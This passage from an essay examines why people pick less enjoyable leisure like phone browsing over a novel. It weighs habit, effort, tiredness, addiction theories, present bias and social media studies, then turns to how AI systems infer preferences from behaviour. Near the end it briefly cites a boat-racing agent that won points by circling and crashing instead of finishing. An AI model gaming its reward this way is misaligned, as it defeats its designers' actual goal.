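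Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that mental fatigue makes it harder to stop an action already under way. In many versions of the Go/No-go task, most signals require a press, so pressing becomes the default and holding back is difficult. Dang's participants did worse at this task after concentrating for half an hour or more. The default was only a few minutes old and had nothing to do with enjoyment, so it was very different from an everyday habit. A closer test would have people concentrate for the same 30 to 40 minutes, then check whether they kept up an old habit after they had stopped wanting its result.

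Tiredness could also strengthen defaults without weakening any special capacity. Keramati and colleagues propose that people stop to think only when thinking is worth the time it takes. If tiredness makes thinking unpleasant as well as slow, fewer choices will seem worth thinking about, and people will more often act on what has worked before. Tiredness would then strengthen good and bad habits alike, as Neal, Wood and Drolet predicted, but a strong enough reason could still make a tired person stop and choose.

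## How habit, effort and tiredness combine in everyday leisure

Habit, effort and tiredness can all influence the same evening. A simple formula shows how they might combine for the man on his sofa, who can browse on his phone or read a novel he would enjoy much more:

pull = enjoyment − k × effort + h × H

Pull is how strongly he is drawn to an option. As before, k is how much he minds effort and H is habit strength, while h is how much habit affects his choices. The numbers are made up for illustration, with k = 1 and h = 3.

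| | Enjoyment | Effort | Habit strength | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 − 0.2 + 2.7 = 5.5 |
| Novel | 7 | 3 | 0.1 | 7 − 3 + 0.3 = 4.3 |

People do not always pick the option with the greater pull, so the logistic function turns the difference into a probability:

P(browse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(pull of browsing − pull of novel)))

If the two pulls were equal, he would browse on 50% of evenings. Here the pull toward browsing is stronger by 1.2, so he browses on about 77% of them. If only enjoyment mattered, he would browse on 2%.

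| What changes | Pull of browsing | Pull of novel | Chance of browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 4.3 | 77% |
| He is tired (k = 1.5) | 5.4 | 2.8 | 93% |
| The book is within reach (effort 0.5) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 21% |
| Habit has no influence (h = 0) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 23% |
| Effort has no influence (k = 0) | 5.7 | 7.3 | 17% |
| He is tired, but the book is within reach | 5.4 | 6.55 | 24% |

With these numbers, neither habit nor effort alone would make him browse on most evenings, but together they do. Tiredness raises the chance of browsing by 16 percentage points when the book is in another room, but by only 3 when it is within reach, because k multiplies the effort and a book within reach takes little effort.

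The 21% for a book within reach is probably too low, because moving the book removes the walk but not the effort of getting into the story. Alexander also compares a great novel with a book of one-line jokes. The jokes are funny from any page, but the novel's reader first has to get to know its characters and learn its invented words. If moving the book lowers the effort only from 3 to 2, browsing still happens on 55% of evenings.

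The formula also simplifies by assuming that people's dislike of effort grows in proportion to the effort, although people in the grip experiments barely minded small efforts. Adding habit to enjoyment is another simplification, because on the value-free account they are different kinds of thing.

Habit strength also changes with what he does. Suppose it follows the value-free rule with α = 0.05, and the habit strengths of browsing and reading always add up to 1. A rested man who browses on 77% of evenings can't maintain a browsing habit strength of 0.9, because he reads on the other 23%. On average, the habit weakens until, after about 25 evenings, he is as likely to read as to browse, and it keeps weakening after that. If he is tired every evening, the habit stays strong and he keeps browsing on about 95% of evenings. Someone equally tired who starts with a strong reading habit browses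 on only about 10% of evenings, and that rate is also stable. Other numbers would give other results, but this example shows how regular tiredness could preserve a habit that would otherwise fade.

### What people enjoy in their free time

The formula assumes that people often choose the less enjoyable of two activities. Researchers have tested this assumption with experience sampling, signaling people at random moments and asking what they are doing and how they feel.

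In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers this way for a week to study flow, a state of absorption in something demanding but within one's ability. The workers reported most of their flow at work, yet they were more motivated during leisure. Psychologists call this the paradox of work, and it seems to show that people want the less rewarding of two things.

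Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, give two reasons to doubt the earlier study's findings. It measured flow only indirectly, counting people as in flow whenever the challenge and their skill were both above their personal average, which is more likely at work. It also judged motivation by whether people wished they were doing something else. Someone who likes their job may still say yes because they are thinking of a date that evening.

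Engeser and Baumann therefore asked 100 employees directly about flow and happiness, seven times a day for a week. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Most of the remaining reports came from chores, meals and travel.

| Activity | Share of reports | Flow | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 35% | 5.28 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure | 20% | 5.20 | 5.45 |
| Passive leisure | 10% | 4.33 | 5.24 |

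People were slightly more absorbed at work than in active leisure, but happier in both kinds of leisure. Their preference for leisure over work therefore matches what they enjoyed, which resolves much of the paradox. Engeser and Baumann also expected people to be happier in their free time after experiencing flow at work, but found no sign of this.

In Engeser and Baumann's study, people rated their happiness at about 5.6 or 5.7 during sport, creative hobbies and walks, and 5.2 while watching television or films or listening to music. Yet each of the three happier activities made up only about 2% of reports, compared with 6% for watching and listening. People may neglect what they enjoy most, but the same pattern would appear if they went running only when they already felt good, and some activities, such as gardening, need daylight. The results also can't show whether people are happier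 reading a novel or browsing a website, because the study put reading and surfing the internet in the same category. The signals to report stopped at nine in the evening, so the study missed some of the hours when tired people choose between a book and the internet.

L. Parker Schiffer and Tomi-Ann Roberts studied why people neglect activities that they expect to make them happy. They were interested in activities that produce flow, which Aamodt (2017) describes as having clear rules and requiring challenge and a lot of energy. Jarrett (2017) reports in *We know what will make us happy, why do we watch TV* that they surveyed nearly 300 people online about dozens of activities. Participants associated the more effortful activities with lasting happiness but spent more time on passive ones such as watching television. They did an activity less often if it seemed daunting, but the researchers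 were surprised to find that they were not put off by how much effort it seemed to take.

Participants also rated the demanding activities as less enjoyable, so they may mostly have been doing what they expected to enjoy at the time. In that case, the gap is between what they wanted and what they thought was good for them in the long run. Thinking an activity is good for you is closer to approving of it than to liking it. Alexander's case is different because he was already enjoying his book.

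The finding about effort fits poorly with the formula, which predicts that people avoid activities that take more work. It makes more sense if the main obstacle is getting started. Someone may dread the first five minutes of an hour's run but not mind the rest. Schiffer and Roberts recommend preparing in advance, such as by laying out gym clothes or an easel the night before, though they did not test this. An activity may also seem daunting because a person rarely does it.

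In five experiments reported in *Skills make you happy*, people said they were happier while doing activities that improve with practice than while doing low-skill ones such as watching television, and greater flow helped explain the difference. According to the paper, consumers correctly recognise that the more skilled activities bring more happiness, so ignorance probably isn't the main reason they choose something else.

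### Likes and the effort of posting

Social media offer a better test of habit and effort because the sites record exactly what people do and when. But most studies count posts, and a person can browse all evening without posting anything. Posting also takes more effort than browsing, since the user has to take a picture or think of something to write.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They treated likes as the reward for posting. They modified a model that the neuroscientist Yael Niv developed to explain how often rats press levers, as a team member describes in *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*.

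In the model, people decide how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes a lot of effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. A simple formula with both features is:

cost = C/τ + R̄τ

Here τ is the time between posts, C is how much the person minds the effort of posting, and R̄ is the average rate of reward, as in Keramati's rule for when to stop and think. The best gap between posts is τ = √(C/R̄). If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, that gap is two days. If likes come in four times as fast, it falls to one day.

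Real users behaved roughly as the model predicts. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (eight hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter. The model fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than one in which likes had no effect. Versions without an effort cost also fitted less well.

However, nobody measured how hard people found posting. C is the number that best fits the timing of a person's posts, so it will also be high for someone who posts rarely because he has little to show. The link with likes could also have another cause, since a good holiday gives people more pictures to post and the pictures are more popular.

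To address the second problem, Lindström and colleagues gave 176 people 25 minutes to post humorous pictures on an imitation social media site and controlled how many likes each post received. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received 0 to 9 likes per post than when they received 10 to 19. Likes therefore affect posting, but doubling or tripling them makes only a modest difference.

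*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* applied a similar model to adolescents and adults on Instagram. The adolescents adjusted faster to changes in likes, but their estimated effort cost did not differ significantly from the adults'. In an experiment, a drop in likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. Mood is closer to enjoyment than the timing of posts is, so this is some evidence that likes affect how people feel as well as what they do.

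### Whether habitual users still respond to likes

If posting has become a habit, cues such as the sofa or the app's icon should trigger it regardless of how many likes people expect. Anderson and Wood (2023) tested this in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, first by reanalysing Lindström's Instagram data. Likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. They treat this result as preliminary because they measured habit by posting frequency, which overlaps with the outcome, the time between posts.

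The researchers then tracked 121 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m., so they knew which reactions had arrived before each new post. Participants also rated how automatic posting felt. Those with weak habits posted again sooner after getting more positive reactions, but those with strong habits did not.

The habitual posters said feedback mattered to them at least as much as it did to others, and they predicted that positive reactions would make them post more often. Their behavior differed from both their stated concern for feedback and their prediction.

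This is some of the best evidence of habit outside the laboratory, but it has another possible explanation. A person who has posted hundreds of times has a good idea of how people will react, so he learns little from the response to one more post. He could be acting on a well-established stored value and still enjoy the likes. The evidence also doesn't come from an outcome devaluation test, which would require making the likes worthless.

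The result also depended partly on the analysis. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by past posting frequency, infrequent posters' response to positive reactions was not quite significant (p = .067). The difference between people with weak and strong habits did not appear when the analysis counted reactions to the previous five posts, although few people had posted often enough for a good test.

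Their last study examined a 2007 change to Facebook that was meant to draw more attention to users' own posts and those of their friends. Occasional users began posting more, but the new features disrupted frequent users' posting. Habits depend on familiar cues, so this kind of change should disrupt them. But a new layout also makes a practised action take more effort until people learn where everything is, so effort could have contributed.

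### Likes and depression

Depression often makes people enjoy things less. If people with depression respond to likes on social media as much as others do, or more, they could be wanting a reward without enjoying it much.

In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets containing more than 17 million Twitter posts by 7,736 people. They measured how strongly the average number of likes per post on one day predicted how much a person posted the next day. In one dataset, they identified people who had mentioned a depression diagnosis on Twitter. In the other two, they used questionnaires to measure depressive symptoms. In all three, the link between likes and later posting was more positive among people with depression or more severe symptoms. This was unexpected because depressed people usually respond less to rewards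 in laboratory studies.

The differences were very small, with standardised coefficients between 0.008 and 0.026. In the third dataset, people on average posted slightly less after a day with more likes, so for many of them likes did not seem to encourage posting. Retweets, another sign of approval, were not consistently linked with depression. Mirea and colleagues also found that people with more compulsive symptoms posted more consistently from day to day, which they suggest may reflect habit, but this link did not hold after further statistical controls.

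In the accompanying editorial *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, Huys and Orben (2026) suggest that people with depression may feel compelled to pursue rewards that no longer contribute to their well-being. That would be wanting without liking, but Mirea's study can't confirm it because nobody asked participants how much they enjoyed the likes. People with depression may have enjoyed them more than others did, especially if they had little company offline.

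It is also unclear whether sensitivity to likes on social media precedes poor mental health or follows it. Huys and Orben describe a 2026 preprint in which greater sensitivity to likes predicted a later decline in mental health, but poorer mental health did not predict greater sensitivity. They cite another preprint that found no neurocognitive signs of established addictions in social media use.

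### Paying people to use their phones less

The largest experiment on social media and self-control, reported in *Digital Addiction*, changed how much people used their phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a drop of 39%. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

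Separately, 60% of participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. They were free to ignore it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The tool cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which suggests they expected to need help sticking to their plans.

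Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much of people's use came from self-control problems, which they define as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. The model includes a stock of past use, s, which makes the apps more attractive:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is how much someone uses the apps in period t, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the effect of past use carries over. A separate term adds temptation at the moment of choice. The researchers took the 22-minute reduction from the limits as the immediate effect of removing temptation. But using the apps less today also makes them less attractive tomorrow, which reduces use further. Once this habit effect has built up, the model predicts a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

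Economists call the effect of past use, s, "habit formation", but the term covers much more than a link between a cue and an action. Past use could also make an app more attractive because someone now follows more people on it or has joined a conversation there. After three weeks of using their phones less, participants may have found other things to do. The lasting effect of the payments therefore doesn't show that cues had been triggering their use.

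One result suggests that people know about these lasting effects but don't act on them. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would still affect their use after the payments ended. They also learned about the payments three weeks early, so they could have made the paid period easier by cutting down beforehand. They cut down by only about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who fully accounts for the future effects.

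The 31% is mainly a gap between wanting and approving, because it compares what people did with what they would have chosen in advance. It doesn't mean they disliked a third of their time on the apps. If the extra time had been much less enjoyable than what replaced it, people should have become happier when they cut down. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, but this came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. One plausible reading is that people enjoyed the replacement activities about as much as the apps, though the experiment did not measure enjoyment during either.

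Experiments in which people stop using a site altogether have found similarly small benefits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026) that, in a 2020 study, four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05.

Participants varied widely around these averages. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while around 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. The man on the sofa may resemble those who wanted to cut down, but many people who spend the evening on their phones seem content with it.

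The 31% estimate also has practical limits. The experiment began early in the pandemic, and participants were not representative of American adults, although adjusting for this raises the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits, so offering the tool without that guidance would probably have had less effect. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and they may be harder to stop watching.

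### Habit or effort

People can make the same choices for very different reasons. In the formula, the man on the sofa browses on 77% of evenings. So does someone with no browsing habit who minds effort nearly twice as much (h = 0 and k = 1.86), and someone who doesn't mind effort but responds more than twice as strongly to habit (k = 0 and h = 6.5). To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure or change habit and effort separately, and the studies of leisure did at most part of this.

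| Study | Enjoyment | Effort | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engeser and Baumann | Happiness at the time | Not measured | Not measured |
| Schiffer and Roberts | Expected enjoyment | Participants' ratings | Only how often people did each activity |
| Lindström and colleagues | Not measured | Estimated from the timing of posts | Not measured |
| Anderson and Wood | Only how much feedback mattered | Not measured | Automaticity ratings and posting frequency |
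| Mirea and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Only consistency of posting from day to day |
| Allcott and colleagues | Only general well-being | Not measured | Only lasting effects of past use |

None of them tested how tiredness affects people's choices either. The formula predicts that tiredness matters most when the better option takes more effort, but this remains untested in everyday leisure.

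Even a successful intervention can leave the cause unclear. Suppose the man sets a limit on his phone that takes some trouble to get around, raising the effort of browsing from 0.2 to 2. His chance of browsing falls from 77% to 35% because his habit is harder to act on, but the habit is as strong as before. An observer might wrongly conclude that the limit had cured it.

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some people who reached their limit could get more time after a delay, which the researchers set at random to 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, while others could not get more time at all. Everyone had similar cues on their phones, so comparing the groups would show how much the delay itself mattered. The researchers left that comparison for a separate paper. If two minutes reduced use almost as much as twenty, small obstacles would have an outsized effect, as Alexander suspected. But waiting takes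 time and little effort, so researchers would still need to vary effort separately.

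## Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

If the man leaves the novel on the armrest, sets a limit on his phone, and still browses most evenings, the cause could be habit. It could also be a strong desire for the next post, even if the posts give him little pleasure. A theory from addiction research explains how such a desire could develop, and it is the most serious alternative to habit and effort as an explanation for why wanting and liking diverge.

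### Wanting that grows with exposure

Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. Sensitization is the opposite of tolerance, meaning that a drug's effect increases with repeated use. According to the theory, repeated use with breaks makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. Since this system produces incentive salience and not pleasure, the cues trigger more and more wanting, while liking stays level or falls. The change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

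The extra wanting comes in bursts and depends on the setting. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke. They typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they can't have one, but start to crave one towards the end.

Habits also develop through repetition and respond to cues, but a habit cue triggers a particular action. A sensitized cue makes a person want the reward, so they may try anything that could get it.

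In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides evidence that dopamine can cause such a change. Up to 45% of patients taking drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. Some patients also crave far more of the dopamine-boosting drug L-Dopa than their doctors prescribe, although they don't like it more than other patients do.

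The cocaine users who pressed a button for a dose they couldn't feel show that people can want a drug without noticing its effects. The dose had no detectable effect on their heart or blood pressure either. Marian Fischman, who ran the experiment, said that users "often insist that they were sampling equally" from the two buttons and that both delivered placebo. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

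Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. The results rule out the idea that people pursue a drug only for an effect they can feel, but they are weaker evidence for sensitization in particular, because a stored value could produce the same behaviour. If the drug acts on the brain's learning signals without the user noticing, each press of the cocaine button could increase the value stored for pressing it.

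Researchers produced the most extreme separation of wanting from liking in rats. They used light to stimulate a rat's amygdala, a region that can recruit the dopamine system, whenever the rat came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation doesn't make things more pleasant, so the rats seem to have wanted something that only hurt them. This shows that the brain can produce such a desire, but here it took direct stimulation.

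Critics doubt that incentive-sensitization theory covers every drug. In two brain-scan studies, people dependent on heroin showed no measurable rise in dopamine after taking an opioid. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that these people had taken methadone only a day earlier, and that tolerance can hide sensitization for weeks. They add that such scans are insensitive, because a change of 8–9% in the scan signal, which another team found after giving morphine to people who were not dependent, may reflect a nearly fivefold increase in dopamine. They acknowledge that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

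It is less clear how much the theory explains about ordinary evenings. Robinson and Berridge developed it to explain compulsive drug use, and they think many drug users never become sensitized. They now believe that some people also become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug. Their main evidence is that the relevant cues provoke unusually strong brain responses in these people, but those responses alone can't show whether repetition caused the sensitivity or they were more sensitive to begin with. Sensitization could also explain why someone browses half an hour longer than he would like, but there is little direct evidence for this.

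### Is addiction a habit?

Researchers have argued most about habit and sensitization in the study of addiction. According to *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel’s Principles*, Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed in 2005 that drug use begins as a goal-directed action, becomes a habit, and then a compulsion. On this view, control moves from the ventral to the dorsal striatum, and cues come to trigger drug-seeking whatever its consequences. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a 2026 review, concludes that education and motivation alone often fail at this stage, so treatment also has to target the automatic response.

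The habit theory fits some familiar lapses. Robinson and Berridge quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was already smoking. Guthrie was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing.

But Guthrie smoked because he wasn't paying attention, whereas people with addictions often take drugs while fully aware of what they are doing and wishing they could stop. Everitt and his colleagues therefore suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge answer that a feeling of having to do something is a form of motivation, so this explanation relies mostly on excessive wanting.

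They also object to inferring habit from outcome devaluation. If an animal keeps working for a reward that has lost its value, this shows only that something other than the reward's current value is driving the action. That could be habit, or it could be intense wanting triggered by a cue, as in the rats that returned to the shock rod. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum doesn't distinguish between the two, because this area also contributes to motivation. Rodents will work to have it stimulated, and among people with cocaine addiction, those with larger dopamine increases there in response to drug cues report stronger craving.

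Their other main objection is that getting drugs often takes ingenuity. A person may have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase, and the problems change from day to day. A fixed response to a cue couldn't solve them. This is a convincing objection to the claim that addiction is only habit, but parts of the process could still be habitual. Someone might plan carefully to buy cigarettes and then light them without thinking.

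Clinicians also disagree about whether drug-taking habits make drug use compulsive, though neither side denies that people form such habits. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* that the idea of compulsion developed in animal experiments doesn't match what happens in patients. Ersche (2024) replies in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that they emphasise the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder but leave out the similarities. For example, they contrast the pleasure of alcohol with the relief from anxiety that patients with the disorder get from avoiding things, but don't mention that hoarding can be rewarding in itself. Heinz and colleagues defended their criticism in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025).

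The human evidence for the habit theory is mixed. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026), in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, report that people with cocaine use disorder score higher on a questionnaire about habitual tendencies, and that those who have used cocaine longer score higher still. But laboratory studies do not consistently find that people with drug addictions rely more on habit. Most of these studies teach people a new habit with neutral pictures and rewards, so they test how easily people form habits, not whether their drug use is a habit.

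Van Timmeren and Clark found no outcome devaluation studies in people with gambling disorder, but they found six studies that used the "two-step task", which measures whether people rely on planning or on stored values. Participants choose one of two boxes. Each box usually leads to a particular pair of further boxes but sometimes leads to the other pair. If a reward follows the unusual route, someone who plans will switch to the other first box, because it is more likely to lead back to the rewarded pair, while someone who relies on stored values will repeat their first choice.

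Five of the six studies compared people with and without gambling problems. Three of these found less planning in those with gambling problems, and the other two found no clear difference. In the sixth study, 30 regular slot-machine players planned more in a real casino than in a café, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If the casino's lights and sounds were triggering habits, planning should have been lower there. But the players were doing an unfamiliar task in the casino, not playing the machines, so their gambling could still have been habitual.

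### Whether wanting normally follows enjoyment

Everitt, Robbins, Robinson and Berridge try to explain cases in which motivation has gone wrong. Rolls (2025) argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that such cases are exceptions. He thinks wanting and liking normally rise and fall together and separate mainly when something interferes with the dopamine system, as in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine.

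His evidence comes mostly from hunger. When monkeys had drunk as much glucose as they wanted, neurons that respond to food stopped responding to glucose but still responded to peanuts. Rolls and his colleagues later found the same effect in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that represents reward. People who ate one food until they were full rated its pleasantness at about zero, or slightly below. When they unexpectedly got a different food as a second course, they found it pleasant and ate more.

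These experiments show that hunger changes wanting and liking together. They don't show how often other influences separate the two, because the food was in front of the participants and took almost no effort to get. For the animals, wanting and liking also match partly by definition, since Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. The people's pleasantness ratings are better evidence because they measure liking separately.

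Rolls also accepts that a well-learned habit continues after its result has lost its value, which happens in healthy animals. His claim is therefore best understood as a starting assumption that people probably enjoy what they often do, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The studies of leisure partly support this. Engeser and Baumann's employees, for instance, were happier in their free time than at work, as one would expect of people who look forward to the weekend.

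### Costs now and pleasure later

Present bias can separate wanting from liking in a healthy person with no habit. Economists often write it as:

value now = r₀ + β(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward in the present period minus its cost, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the corresponding values for later periods. The discount factor δ reduces value a little for each period of delay. The additional factor β represents present bias and reduces the weight of all later rewards and costs. There is no present bias if β is 1, while a β of 0.5 makes anything in the future count half as much as it otherwise would.

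In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) measured β with tedious work. They asked Berkeley students to copy out blurry Greek letters and play partial games of Tetris over several weeks, and paid them $100 at the end. In the first week, the students divided the tasks between the second and third weeks, and in the second week they divided them again. Pay was the same whichever week they worked, so their choices affected only the timing of the effort.

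The 80 students in the main analysis initially assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week. Once that week arrived, they assigned it 24.1, a drop of 9.3%. This corresponds to a β of about 0.89. When the same students divided money between dates, β was 0.97 or higher, so they were more present-biased about work than about money.

Many of them seemed to know this about themselves. Before a second round of the experiment, 59% chose a free option that made their earlier plan more likely to count. These students had cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for the others. But when the option cost even 25 cents, 91% turned it down.

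A β of 0.89 is a modest bias, but it can matter when two options are close. In the earlier example, a book gives 8 units of pleasure later but takes 3 units of effort now, while browsing gives 4 units of pleasure at once. The book's value is 8β − 3, which is 4.1 at β = 0.89, so the man narrowly chooses to read. He browses only if β is below 0.875. This calculation may still overstate the effect, because the experiment counted a whole day as "the present", and the pleasure of a novel may be only twenty minutes away.

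The experiment may also have underestimated the bias, because only one of each student's many choices counted, and the computer picked it at random. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and were far more present-biased when their decision was certain to take effect.

But people don't always put off unpleasant work. Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, used the same Greek-letter task but had people do the whole batch on a single day. The 52 participants with the most complete data chose to do the work straight away in 78% of their choices between two dates. When waiting would have meant less work, for example 20 chores tomorrow instead of 25 today, people still chose to do it at once 52% of the time, although a present-biased person should have waited.

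Freeman and Laughren considered dread of the task as an explanation, but found that it should also have made Augenblick's students do more work early. They point out that their own participants could finish the whole job at once, while Augenblick's could only move some of it. People may like to get started on a task or to have it behind them, so a person can want to do chores immediately without liking them. A novel offers less of this relief, since it takes many evenings to finish and nobody is waiting for the reader to finish it.

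### Occasional, unpredictable rewards

Alexander describes a novice golfer who plays badly on almost every hole and is constantly annoyed with himself. Now and then he plays a hole well and thinks he has finally learned how to play. He keeps playing, although he may not like it much. Similarly, someone at a slot machine may hate losing but stay for fear of leaving just before his luck changes.

Unpredictability could keep people doing an activity in at least two ways. It may increase wanting directly. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats found a cue more attractive when it led to food half the time than when it always did. Unpredictability also makes it harder to notice that the activity has got worse. If every post on a website is funny, a single dull one is a sign that something has changed. If only one in ten is funny, ten posts in a row will all be dull about 35% of the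 time by chance, so such a run gives the reader little reason to leave.

Gambling's unpredictable rewards may slow habit formation. Van Timmeren and Clark note that habits develop more slowly when rewards depend on the number of responses, as they do on a slot machine, than when they depend on time. Uncertainty may also slow habit formation by keeping a player's attention on what he is doing. But excitement and escape from worry come with every bet, win or lose, and these steady rewards could build a habit. Modern machines also play winning sounds when a player gets back less than he bet, so the game may feel more rewarding than it is.

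### Wrong forecasts and other aims

A person may also choose the less enjoyable option because he misjudges how enjoyable the alternatives are. In 2011, Matthew Ruby, Elizabeth Dunn and three colleagues reported that people underestimated how much they would enjoy exercising, largely because they focused on the unpleasant first few minutes. Participants became more willing to exercise after the researchers led them to expect more enjoyment. Someone who focuses on a novel's confusing opening could make the same mistake. Such a misjudgment can't fully explain Alexander's case, because he was already enjoying his book.

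People can also misjudge how much free time they will have. The man may leave the novel for the weekend because he expects to be less busy then. In an experiment by the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors, people changed their plans after receiving information about their own past choices. Present bias alone could not explain how the plans changed, but excessive optimism about future free time could. If the man learned that he had read nothing on the last six weekends, he might start tonight.

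In other cases people are aiming at something other than enjoyment, so the divergence isn't a fault. A man may visit a difficult relative out of duty, or finish a dull television series so that he can talk about it with colleagues. Rolls gives the example of people who decide not to have children so they can devote themselves to science, medicine, music or literature. He thinks reasoning lets people pursue such long-term plans even when they conflict with what their emotions find most rewarding. People often approve of their own choices of this kind, though someone who keeps up with a series only because he fears being left out may not.

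### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about the man on the sofa. For each explanation, the table shows what would happen to his browsing after each of four changes if that explanation alone were true.

| Explanation | He sits somewhere without the usual cues | The website becomes dull | The book takes less effort to start | He learns how much he would enjoy the book |
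|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Falls at once | Continues for a while | Little change | Little change unless he stops to think |
| Effort | Little change | Falls | Falls | Falls only if the extra enjoyment outweighs the effort |
| Incentive sensitization | Falls, but returns when he meets a cue | Continues if cues still trigger wanting | Little change while the urge is strong | Little change |
| Present bias | Little change | Falls | Falls | Little change if the enjoyment comes later |
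| Unpredictable rewards | Falls only if the cues signal a possible reward | Falls slowly, because dull spells are normal | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong forecast | Little change | Falls once he notices | Falls if he tries the book and finds out | Falls if he believes it |
| Another aim | Little change | Continues if browsing still serves the aim | Little change | Little change |

Making the website dull is the standard test for habit, but in four of the seven rows browsing can continue for a while afterwards. Putting the book within reach can't separate effort from present bias, because a present-biased person minds immediate effort most. A better test for present bias is to ask him in the morning what he wants to do that evening. If he picks the book in the morning but the website at night, and the effort is the same, then the timing of the choice matters.

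Researchers have tried each of the four changes, usually on different people and behaviours, but no one seems to have made all four with the same people and an everyday activity such as browsing. Neal, Wood and their colleagues removed a cue and spoiled the result by serving stale popcorn in a meeting room, but leaving the cinema also removed the aim of having a night at the films. Laboratory devaluation tests have mostly failed to show that longer training makes people less flexible. Experiments that varied the effort of getting snacks found modest effects. Ruby and colleagues changed how much people expected to enjoy exercise, but measured intentions to exercise rather than actual exercise.

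Even with all four, habit and incentive sensitization would be hard to separate because their rows are so similar. Blocking the usual action might help. Suppose the man moves the app to a different screen on his phone. If he opens it out of habit, he should tap the old spot, find nothing, and often put the phone down. If a cue has made him want the next post badly, he should go looking for the app. But he would also look for it if he were waiting for a message from a friend, so the researcher would have to ask him why he looked.

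## What AI systems can infer from choices shaped by habit and effort

A researcher can ask the man why he went looking for the app, but many AI systems learn about people only from what they do. A recommender records what he opens and how long he stays. A household robot would see whether he picks up the phone or the book. A system meant to help him has to infer what he wants, and both habit and effort can make that inference wrong.

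### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system gets a numerical reward for some outcomes and learns to earn more of it. Its designers have to specify the reward, and they can get it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which a system got a high score by going in circles and crashing, without ever finishing the course.

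Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two purposes that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for it in 2000: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward that would let it act well. Knowing the reward is more useful than copying the behaviour. A system that knew what a man was trying to get by browsing could look for a better way to get it, rather than just browsing whenever he does.

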